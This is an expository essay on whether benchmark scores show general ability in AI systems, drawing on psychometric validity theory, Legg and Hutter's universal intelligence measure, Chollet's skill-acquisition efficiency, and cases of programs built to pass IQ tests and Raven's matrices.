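# Testing AI systems for abilities they were not built to have

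## What a test score shows, and where a system's purpose enters

Researchers and companies compare AI systems mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, meaning single questions or tasks, and a rule for scoring the answers. It is usually named after an ability such as reasoning or coding, which makes it easy to infer "this system reasons well" from "this system scored 80%". Psychologists have argued for about a century over when that inference is sound for people. With AI there is a further difficulty that rarely arises in human testing, because engineers build every system for some purpose, and sometimes that purpose is to score well on the test.

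Suppose a test called "reasoning" has 100 short puzzles in written English, ten of which describe a chess position and ask for the best move. A chess engine only searches through possible moves and cannot read English, so its owner writes a script that finds the chess positions and translates them. The engine gets those ten right and no others. A second program scores 90 because its author worked through the published practice puzzles and wrote a separate routine for each type. A general chatbot scores 70. Hardly anyone would conclude that the second program is the best reasoner of the three, but it is harder to say exactly what is wrong with that conclusion. The author wrote the program for the test, but students study for exams too, and examiners still accept their results.

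An ability is a lasting property of a system that explains its success across many tasks. General ability extends to tasks that nobody specifically designed or trained the system to do. The chess engine is a narrow system because its makers optimised it for one task. The program that scored 90 is a purpose-built system, which is a narrow system built for the test itself. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, manages its memory and passes on its actions, and the script that serves the chess engine is a simple example. Preparation is everything in a system's design or training that bears on a particular test, from practice on similar items to hand-written strategies like those in the program that scored 90.

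### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The usual definition of validity comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint handbook of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a test score for a given use. *The Standards* calls the bare phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. One of its examples is a test of readiness for kindergarten. If high scorers later do well at kindergarten tasks, the score is a good predictor of performance on those tasks. A school district that turns low scorers away for their own benefit needs different evidence, because those children might gain the most from attending.

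The same goes for the imagined ranking. A score of 90 is quite good evidence that the program will solve about nine in ten new puzzles of these types, but poor evidence that it reasons well. Both interpretations use the same score from the same test, so the problem cannot lie in the test alone.

Reasoning is what psychologists call a construct, a property that a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) showed how one might defend the claim that a test measures a construct. Suppose scores on some test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating needs no further defence. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might instead measure academic ambition. The psychologist therefore looks for more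 evidence, and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. The interpretation depends on how well the findings as a whole match the set of relations that theory predicts, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network.

Later writers turned this into a general account of validity as argument. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated every kind of evidence, from the content of the test items to the social consequences of using the scores, as bearing on the single question of what the scores mean. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, argued for stating each step of the argument so that critics can see which step is weak. For the reasoning test, the steps might be that the puzzles represent reasoning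 problems in general, that little besides reasoning affects the scores, and that systems that do well on the test also do well on reasoning problems elsewhere. All three look doubtful for the purpose-built program, and the last is easy to check.

### The causal account

A group of Dutch psychologists thinks this tradition is mistaken. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) says that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. This definition makes validity a property of tests again, and one that a test either has or lacks. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) had already expressed the same idea by calling a test valid when the sentence "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true.

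Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), makes the longer case. It argues that a reading can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but a scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the same discharge and its distance, but a microphone still does not measure light. Both cases lack a causal path from the attribute to the reading. Borsboom also criticises the use of a nomological network, which defines an attribute by its relations to other variables. If "intelligence" means whatever goes up with general knowledge and down with criminal behaviour, far too many things fit the description. Borsboom argues that psychology has never had theories precise enough to pick out one attribute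 in this way.

The objection is, if anything, stronger for AI, because researchers have had less time to build such theories for machines. But the causal account is also hard to apply to AI, because its first condition is that the attribute exists. It is an open question whether "reasoning" names one attribute of a chatbot, and another whether a chess engine has the same attribute to a lesser degree. If the attribute does not exist, the test is not valid for anything, and the definition does not help researchers decide which weaker conclusions the scores might still support.

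The disagreement matters less in practice than the tone of the debate suggests. Borsboom separates validity, which is a fact about the test, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether the test is valid, and most of what the argument-based writers describe is validation. The two sides nearly agree on how to do that work. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study the processes through which the attribute affects the score. Messick, on the argument-based side, thought that direct study of the processes behind people's answers was possibly the most illuminating evidence of all. For AI systems, it seems reasonable to keep the argument-based definition, which allows for degrees of validity and for several conclusions from one score, and to give the most weight to evidence about what caused the score.

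### Why design intention is not a condition of validity

Neither account mentions the test taker's purpose. Nobody designed people for IQ tests, and no one in the debate thinks this alone invalidates an IQ score. Cronbach and Meehl describe how psychologists first valued the Binet scale, the early intelligence test for children, because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Later, psychologists trusted the scale more than the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would look for whatever was holding back the child's schoolwork or distorting the teachers' opinion. This shift depended on evidence about the scores, not on the children's purpose.

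In the argument-based tradition, scores can describe more than people. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people", but Messick dropped that restriction and let scores describe objects, institutions and situations as well. One of his examples is a school's dropout rate, which schools were not created to have.

A thought experiment also shows that the builders' intention cannot be part of what makes an interpretation of a score valid. In it, two teams write the same program, line for line, one to win the reasoning test and the other to sort parts in a warehouse. Both copies solve the test's puzzles by identical steps and score 90. The score must show the same thing about each copy's ability, because the process behind the answers is the same and only the programmers' intentions differ.

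Intention is still good evidence, because knowing that the author was aiming at the test gives a reason to suspect a particular explanation of the score. Both accounts allow for that suspicion, and on the argument-based account it is a rival hypothesis. In a nearly identical case, AERA, APA and NCME say that the makers of a test meant to assess mathematical reasoning should find out whether people reason about the problem or follow a standard procedure that works only for those items. They also suggest comparing coached and uncoached groups wherever coaching might threaten the interpretation.

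On the causal account, the suspicion is about what causes scores to differ. If twenty programs like the one that scored 90 each had a different number of hand-written routines, their scores would rise with the number of puzzle types their programmers had foreseen. Even if some of the programs also reasoned, that would not explain the differences in score. Among students who have never seen the puzzles, scores might well differ because reasoning differs. A test can therefore work within one population and fail when a very different kind of test taker is added. Borsboom treats this problem as bias, which he separates from validity, so ranking different kinds of system on one test needs a further condition. Psychometricians call it measurement invariance, which requires that test takers of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whatever group they belong to.

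A system can also be well prepared for a test that its developers never meant it to pass. A chatbot's developers may never have heard of the reasoning test, yet its training text may have included half the puzzles with their answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmark makers raise this risk when they reuse exam questions and older datasets. Anyone interpreting the chatbot's score needs to know about this preparation, and an honest statement of the developers' aims would not reveal it.

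Messick distinguished the bad consequences of testing that come from wrong scores, which are measurement problems, from those that come from correct scores, which are policy problems. The objection that it is unfair to rank a chess engine on puzzles in English, since nobody meant it to read, has some merit but combines the two kinds of problem. If the engine cannot reason about anything except chess, last place is an accurate result, even if the contest is pointless. The measurement is at fault if the engine came last because of the language of the questions and the construct does not include language.

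### From "does well on these items" to "has the ability"

The mistake in the imagined ranking is then a jump between two claims. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between such claims for AI benchmarks. It starts with a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might claim that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The first claim goes only a little beyond the evidence, since olympiad problems often require advanced techniques, including linear algebra. The second goes much further, and although it may be true of a given system, the olympiad score alone is weak evidence for it.

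What separates the two claims is their object. Accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion, something a tester can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues match the evidence to the kind of claim:

- If the claim is about the very thing the tester measured, the tester has to show that the items cover the relevant material and that the result holds up in other settings.
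- If the claim is about a different criterion, the tester also needs evidence that scores on the test predict scores on that criterion.
- If the claim is about a construct, the tester has to show in addition that the scores reflect the construct's internal make-up, agree with other measures of it, and do not simply track something else such as memory.

They apply this to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. The benchmark is fairly good evidence of accuracy on questions of that kind. The original GPQA paper lacked most of the evidence needed to support a claim about general reasoning. Nobody had correlated the scores with other tests of reasoning, and it was unclear how far they reflected reasoning rather than specialist knowledge or memorised facts. Salaudeen and colleagues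 add that AI research has no explicit nomological network for its constructs, a complaint Borsboom also made about psychology.

They still conclude that a score that fails as a measure of reasoning can support a narrower claim, and that discarding it would waste information. They even allow for tests that predict something useful although nobody can say which construct they measure. That is sensible for ordinary systems but needs care with purpose-built ones. Suppose that across fifty chatbots, the score on the reasoning test predicts how well each plans a delivery route. The prediction works because both results depend on the same thing in the chatbots. The program that scored 90 has routines for the puzzles and none for routes, so its score doesn't predict how well it plans a route, and no statistic computed on the fifty chatbots would reveal this. Cronbach and Meehl made the general point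 that practical users of tests must rely on constructs to make predictions about new situations.

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers define their construct. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at the leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Filtering by keyword, by a language model and by hand left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for large language models, which 29 expert reviewers coded with a common questionnaire. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, either because the term has many possible meanings or because it has no clear one. Only about two benchmarks in five therefore had a definition that the reviewers considered uncontested. Of all 445 papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct.

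These figures are based on reviewers' judgements. Where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the decimals are not reliable, though the broad picture would hold even with a good deal of error. The reviewers also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their construct as a composite of several sub-abilities. If a tester reports only the total for such a test, a narrow system can get a respectable score by doing well on one part. The chess engine's ten points are a small example of this.

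### Two opposite errors

Messick described two ways in which things outside the construct distort a score. Some make the task easier for certain test takers, whose scores then come out too high. This happens when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading comprehension test, or when a pianist has already practised the piece in a sight-reading test. Others make the task harder, so that scores come out too low. A chemistry exam can demand so much reading that poor readers lose marks for chemistry they know, and an unfamiliar answer format can have the same effect on an AI system. An irrelevant demand of this kind is anything a test requires for a good score that is not part of the construct. Such demands are fairly common. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they studied required answers in a structured format, which some models can find difficult in itself.

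For AI systems, the distortions lead to two opposite errors. A tester can credit a purpose-built system with a general ability it lacks, as a reader of the imagined ranking would do with the program that scored 90, or overlook an ability in a system that the test did not suit. The same test can lead to both errors, and applying the same correction to every score would not help, because one score needs to come down and another needs to go up.

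It is also not always clear which error has occurred, because that depends on what the construct includes. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but essential to the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Likewise, the chess engine's owner might extend the harness until it turns many of the other puzzles into positions that the engine can search, raising the score from 10 to 60. If the harness only translates, the old score was too low. But if most of the reasoning lay in finding a way to represent each puzzle, the new score is too high, because the extra 50 points reflect the work of whoever wrote the harness.

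## Definitions of general ability that can be applied to any system

People can disagree about whether the chess engine with the longer harness reasons well because "reasoning" is a vague term, and "general ability" is just as vague. Some researchers have tried to define general ability with a formula that applies to any system, whether a person, a chess engine or a program written for the test, regardless of what the system was built to do. Of the two best-known formulas, one adds up how well a system performs across every possible task, and the other compares what a system learns with how much help it had.

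### Performance in every computable environment

An ordinary IQ test is unsuitable for machines. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that such a test assumes the test taker is not just a collection of special-purpose algorithms for common IQ questions. This assumption is safe for people, but a computer could be such a collection and have a respectable IQ while being almost useless outside the test.

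In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) based their definition on what they found in common among ten definitions of human intelligence that seemed to share an outlook. In their summary, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them, such as a game or a maze.

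A chess engine's goal is to win at chess and a sorting robot's is to sort parts, so it seems unfair to score either on the other's goal. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by giving every agent the same goal, which is to collect as much reward as it can. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. What earns reward differs between environments, and the agent has to find out what it is. People train animals in the same way, rewarding the right behaviour with food, because they can't explain the task to them.

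In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses the number of heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of the heads will change its guess.

Using a reward signal gives every system the same goal, but as Legg and Hutter acknowledge when they discuss animal tests, it also mixes the ability to solve a task with the ability to learn what the task is. A chess engine, for example, has no use for a reward signal because its programmers fixed in advance what counts as winning. The engine should score lower for this if general ability includes finding out what the goal is, but not if it only means solving problems once they are clear.

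An agent's score in a single environment is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter only admit environments in which the total can never exceed 1, so that the sums stay finite. They then combine the scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers all environments within that reward limit whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while an irregular string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 32 times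 as much as one with a 15-bit description.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite sum, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to continue with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

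Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low Υ. It does extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. A crude program gets a higher Υ by keeping a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation, picking the best action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acting at random. This is enough to exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments. The calculation does not depend on what IBM built Deep Blue to do.

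Legg and Hutter's formula does not depend on how the agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they would not care how such a machine worked if it did well across a huge range of environments. On their view, a program with a hand-written routine for nearly everything is no longer narrow.

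Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. A practical test would have to use a finite sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe building such a test as "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter noticed that an agent might learn the order of the environments if it is fixed, so the tester has to reset the agent's memory each time. Even with the resets, a programmer who has seen the finite list of environments could build a system specifically for them.

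### How the weights decide the ranking

When general ability is defined as a weighted average of task scores, the choice of weights can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose a narrow system scores 1 on the first of three tasks and 0 on the others, while a broad system scores 0.5 on all three. The broad system ranks higher if the tasks are weighted equally, but the narrow system ranks higher if the first task gets more than half of the total weight.

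| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Broad system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The broad system gets 0.5 whatever the weights are, so the narrow one leads whenever its task has more than half of the weight. Neither average is wrong. A company that needs the first task done 70% of the time should buy the narrow system. A car passenger puts all the weight on driving. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a theoretically ideal general learner that started with no knowledge of our world, although Google's driving system would do worse than that learner in environments unrelated to driving.

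Legg and Hutter's formula weights each environment by its complexity, K, but the weights still depend on a human choice. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and that length depends on the programming language. Theorists fix the language by choosing one of infinitely many reference machines, idealised computers that run the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That is good enough for many purposes, but K is in the exponent of the weight, so a difference of ten bits can multiply a weight by about a thousand.

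In the toy example, changing the description lengths by at most two bits is enough to reverse the ranking. If the shortest descriptions of the three tasks take 3, 2 and 2 bits on one machine, the weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, and the broad system leads by 0.31 to 0.13. On another machine, whose designer made the first task easy to express, the descriptions might take 1, 3 and 3 bits. The weights would then be 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, and the narrow system would lead by 0.50 to 0.38.

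Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) then proved how large the effect can be in general. Its main example is AIXI, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible Υ on a given reference machine, though no computer could run it. The paper describes an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. When nearly all of the weight is shifted to this environment, AIXI's score drops almost to 0, and an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

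Some choice of weights will also give any computable policy, even "do nothing", a score almost as high as any agent could get. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. They call this weighting dogmatic, because an agent that believed in it would stick to the policy to avoid the punishment. A chess engine that answers every observation with a chess move follows a computable policy, so under some reference machine it scores near the top of the universal intelligence scale.

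Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. A natural machine might give sensible rankings, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt looked for a stable way to rank machines by how easily they imitate each other, but no stable solution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, which still requires choosing the standard. This rule may not exclude much rigging either, because a rigged machine needs few extra bits when the policy it favours is very simple, such as "do nothing".

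The proofs don't establish whether ordinary choices of reference machine would produce absurd results, so Υ could still be a reasonable guide in practice. But they do show that Υ is not an objective scale. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", and Hutter is one of its two inventors. This is a serious problem for ranking narrow and general systems, because the choice of reference machine can again make the ranking depend on a designer's purpose.

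The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s, show that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Giving every problem the same weight, even where the number of problems is finite, therefore doesn't provide a way to tell better methods from worse ones. For example, suppose a system sees two binary digits and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, and after any given pair the next digit is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other. Every rule for predicting the third digit is right in exactly four of the eight, so "repeat the last digit" beats its opposite only if some sequences count for more than others.

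Critics have used these theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that the theorems assume uniform weights, which their measure does not use. But their defense then depends entirely on the case for simplicity, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even someone who accepts the razor could doubt that it justifies the weights. It is a rule about which hypotheses to believe, and it does not obviously follow that success in simple environments is worth more than success in complicated ones.

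Legg and Hutter also wondered whether people would do especially well on their measure, since so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. A hypothetical example gives some reason for this doubt. Suppose people and a simple program take a small test loosely based on the measure. The test taker moves between a few cells, which people see as symbols on a screen, and must learn which moves earn rewards. The program uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

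The program could easily score as well as the people. A table can hold nearly everything worth knowing about a world of a few cells, and people's knowledge of language, objects and each other doesn't help them there. Since almost nobody believes that such a program has the general ability of a person, the tester would have good reason to blame the test. That would be slightly uncomfortable, because the tester would be sure the result was wrong before having a measure that showed it. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl describe were in the same position when they first judged the Binet scale by whether it agreed with teachers.

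### General ability as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that adding up performance is the wrong way to measure general ability, whatever weights are used. His reason is that developers can get high performance without general ability, either by writing the solution into the program or by supplying so much training data that the system has met something close to every situation. For example, OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play in a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and beat top professionals. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

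Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, and playing well is evidence of that ability. A chess program can play well without general ability because its engineers used theirs to build it. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper of a mathematical proof, which are not intelligent even if the mathematician was.

He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form the formula is:

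intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of G / (P + E)]

"Skill" is the threshold at which the tester counts the task as solved, and "value" is how much the tester cares about solving it. The expectation is an average over the courses of training the system might go through, and training that does not lead to the required skill adds nothing. The other three terms use program length, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Each compares some amount of information with the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

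- P stands for priors. It is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training on the task starts.
- E stands for experience. It is the information relevant to the solution that the system receives during training, counted only where it is new to the system. A slow learner that needs to hear the same thing three times is charged three times.
- G stands for generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had both the original system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

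Chollet illustrates the last term, G, with a system that has to label points on a line. It learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. In tasks with high G, the simplest summary of past examples leaves out information needed to handle future ones.

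In an invented example, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A purpose-built program starts with 950 of them and learns the other 50 in training, so P is 0.95 and E is 0.05. Only 50 bits were missing at the start, so G is at most 0.05, and so is the fraction G / (P + E). A quick learner starts with 100 bits and learns the other 900 from examples at the first attempt. If its G is 0.6, its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. A slow learner with the same P and G needs to see everything three times, so its E is 2.7 and its fraction is about 0.21. All three end up equally skilled, but the quick learner's fraction is at least twelve times that of the purpose-built program.

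Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. Machine learning researchers ordinarily test for the first kind of novelty, for example by running a trained model on images that were not in the training set. Chollet wants tests of general ability to use the second kind. He calls this developer-aware generalisation, and it in effect counts the developer as part of the system. The program that scored 90 on the reasoning test shows why this is needed, because every puzzle may have been new to the program, but its author had already worked out how to solve each type.

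P depends on what the initial system contains, not on what its developers intended. Two identical programs contain the same information even if their developers wanted them for different purposes. Likewise, anything relevant that a chatbot learned from its training text before the test counts as part of its priors, whether or not its developers knew it was there.

Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's can give very different scores to the same system. Suppose a system starts with competent routines for ten thousand different jobs and never learns anything more. Its Υ could be quite high with favourable weights, but Chollet's formula would score it near zero because it had hardly anything left to learn. A buyer would be delighted with this system, but a researcher who wants to know how it will handle a new job would not. It is reasonable to use both formulas, since they measure different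 things.

Chollet's definition better fits the idea that general ability extends to tasks nobody prepared the system for. But it is no easier to calculate, and Chollet admits that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and the field has not settled on one since. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six candidates, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, and finds that none is widely accepted. Chen proposes another, based on making predictions and benefiting from them.

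### Narrowing the tasks and sharing the background

Chollet's formula still averages over tasks, with a value for each task, so it has the same problem of how to weight them. He accepts this openly, concluding from the no-free-lunch theorems that a general ability has to be general over some set of tasks, and he proposes the tasks that people care about and can learn.

Chollet argues that people are much less universal than they feel. They can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a map almost immediately, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and helpless in four. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and results in these sports would probably correlate, but that person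 could not survive on the surface of Venus. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale and thinks that measuring machines against human tasks is legitimate and even necessary.

This is a good reply to Leike and Hutter. Nobody cares about an environment that gives no reward ever again after one wrong move, so a tester can fairly leave it out. It also deals with the imagined Q-learning test, because a few cells and symbols are a poor sample of what people do. However, it settles only which tasks count, not how much each one counts. Even if the three tasks in the toy example were ones people care about, such as translation, cooking and bookkeeping, the order of the two systems would still depend on the weights. Chollet says plainly that these values are subjective.

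Restricting the test to human tasks also changes what the score means. A system that is excellent at four-dimensional packing but poor at every task humans do would come last. That ranking is fair if the test is meant to measure human-like general ability, but not if it is meant to measure general ability as such, so the test's name should make clear which of the two it measures.

A second reply is to compare only systems that start from similar knowledge. Chollet takes his list of starting knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that infants are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. A test would rely only on these assumptions, so it would exclude language and learned symbols such as arrows. He built his ARC puzzles, which involve transforming small coloured grids, on this principle.

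Legg and Hutter mention a related option for their own measure: replacing the plain complexity of an environment with its complexity given background knowledge, such as the text of Wikipedia. Environments that are complex on their own but simple given that text then get more weight. In effect, this is another way of choosing the reference machine, with the advantage that everyone can see what went into the choice.

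Requiring systems to share the same background knowledge makes comparisons fairer by excluding some systems. Chollet writes that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, and that systems with fewer are at a disadvantage. A chatbot trained on much of the internet has far more than Core Knowledge, and so does a program whose author has studied the practice puzzles. Taken strictly, the rule would exclude most of the systems people want to rank, although the definition was meant to apply to any system.

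### What a finite test can sample

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that better definitions would help, because they think no dataset can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through oddly assorted rooms until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks which claim to be general are like this museum, and that adding more tasks would not make them general.

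ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers treated as a test of recognising objects in general. Its categories came almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words made for another purpose. In one analysis of the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of language tasks. Its makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats. Of the remaining tasks, two dealt with single sentences, two with similarity and paraphrase, and four with inference. Microsoft nonetheless described a high score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, as a milestone on the way to general AI.

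Their criticism of averages applies to the toy example. They quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom wants at least 99%. Accuracy has the same range on both tasks, but a given score means something different on each. An equal-weight average over such tasks assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on any other.

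This is a convincing criticism of ImageNet and GLUE, but the wider claim that no finite test can support a conclusion about general ability goes too far. Every measurement uses a finite sample, and pollsters learn about millions of voters by surveying a thousand. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about randomness. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, but checking for many kinds of pattern gives useful evidence. They add that nobody should define randomness as passing those checks, because someone could then construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, someone could build a system specifically to pass a test of general ability, even though the system lacks that ability.

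How informative a sample of tasks is depends on how the tester draws it. Suppose a tester defines a large population of tasks, draws 400 at random after the developers have finished the system, and finds that the system solves 60% of them. Its success rate over the whole population is then very likely between 55% and 65%. This holds for a chess engine, a chatbot or a collection of hand-written routines, because the estimate depends on the random draw and not on any assumption about how the system works. The tasks in GLUE were not drawn from a defined population, so this calculation does not apply to them. The estimate also does not cover tasks outside the population, and somebody still has to decide which tasks belong in it and how often each kind should occur.

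Raji and colleagues prefer tests of specific, well-described tasks, along with methods that examine how systems fail, such as auditing for particular harms or removing one component at a time to see what it contributed. This is sound advice for deciding whether to use a system for a given job, but it does not help predict how a system will handle jobs nobody has thought of yet, which is the reason to measure general ability.

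Sometimes a tester can rank two systems without choosing weights, because one of them does at least as well on every task and better on some. This never happens when the tasks include all computable environments, since Leike and Hutter proved that for any two agents that behave differently, one environment favours the first and another favours the second. It can happen on a limited set of tasks, and the ranking then holds for any weights that are positive for every task. When neither system leads in this way, the tester can still publish the scores for each task and state the weights at which the ranking changes. In the toy example, it changes when the first task carries half of the total weight. Readers can then apply their own weights, or use one of the measures that report a system's generality separately from its level of ability.

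## High scores from systems built for the test

Legg and Hutter worried that a computer could have a respectable IQ and be almost useless otherwise. Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe of Monash University in Australia had already described such a program in *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (2003). It had fewer than a thousand lines of code and could do nothing except answer IQ test questions. It recognised a few common types of question, such as number series and letter series, and applied a short routine to each. Its average IQ over a dozen published tests was about 96, close to the human average of 100. It scored above 100 on most of the tests and about 60 on two of them, presumably because fewer of their questions suited its routines.

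Hardly anyone needs to continue a number series in daily life. Psychologists put such items in IQ tests because people who do well on them also tend to do well on vocabulary questions, in mental arithmetic and at school. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and psychologists have found it in nearly every large set of mental tests since. It lets a tester learn about a broad ability from a few narrow items. But the pattern was found in people, who mostly do well on number series because of abilities that also help them elsewhere, such as noticing regularities quickly. Sanghi and Dowe built their program to do well on the test items without giving it those broader abilities.

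An example shows how much this can change what a score means. Suppose a score is the sum of two independent parts, ability and preparation for the items. Among people who have never practised, ability has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points and preparation has one of 3. The variances are the squares of these numbers, 100 and 9, so ability accounts for 100/109, or 92%, of the variance in scores. If both parts follow a bell curve and someone scores 30 points above average, about 28 of those points probably come from ability.

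A group of programs might differ just as much in ability, but if some developers have worked on the items for months and others have never seen them, preparation could have a standard deviation of 30. Ability would then account for only 100/1,000 of the variance, or 10%, even though the items are the same as before. If a program scored 30 points above average, probably only about 3 of those points would come from ability. Prize money makes the problem worse because it gives some developers a reason to work on nothing else.

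### Raven's matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices, first published in 1938, looks harder to prepare a program for because it uses no words or numbers. Each item is a grid of figures with the last one missing, and the test taker chooses the figure that completes the pattern. Many psychologists regard the test as one of the best single measures of general intelligence in people. In *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell found that five kinds of rule covered nearly all the items they studied in the advanced version. In one kind, something grows by a fixed step along each row. They wrote two programs around these rules. One solved 23 of 34 items, about as many as a typical student, and the other solved 32.

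The researchers gave both programs typed descriptions of the figures instead of the figures themselves, so the programs did not have to work out which shapes belonged together. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted to explain how people solve the items. But it meant that the programs took the test with the rules and much of the perception already supplied.

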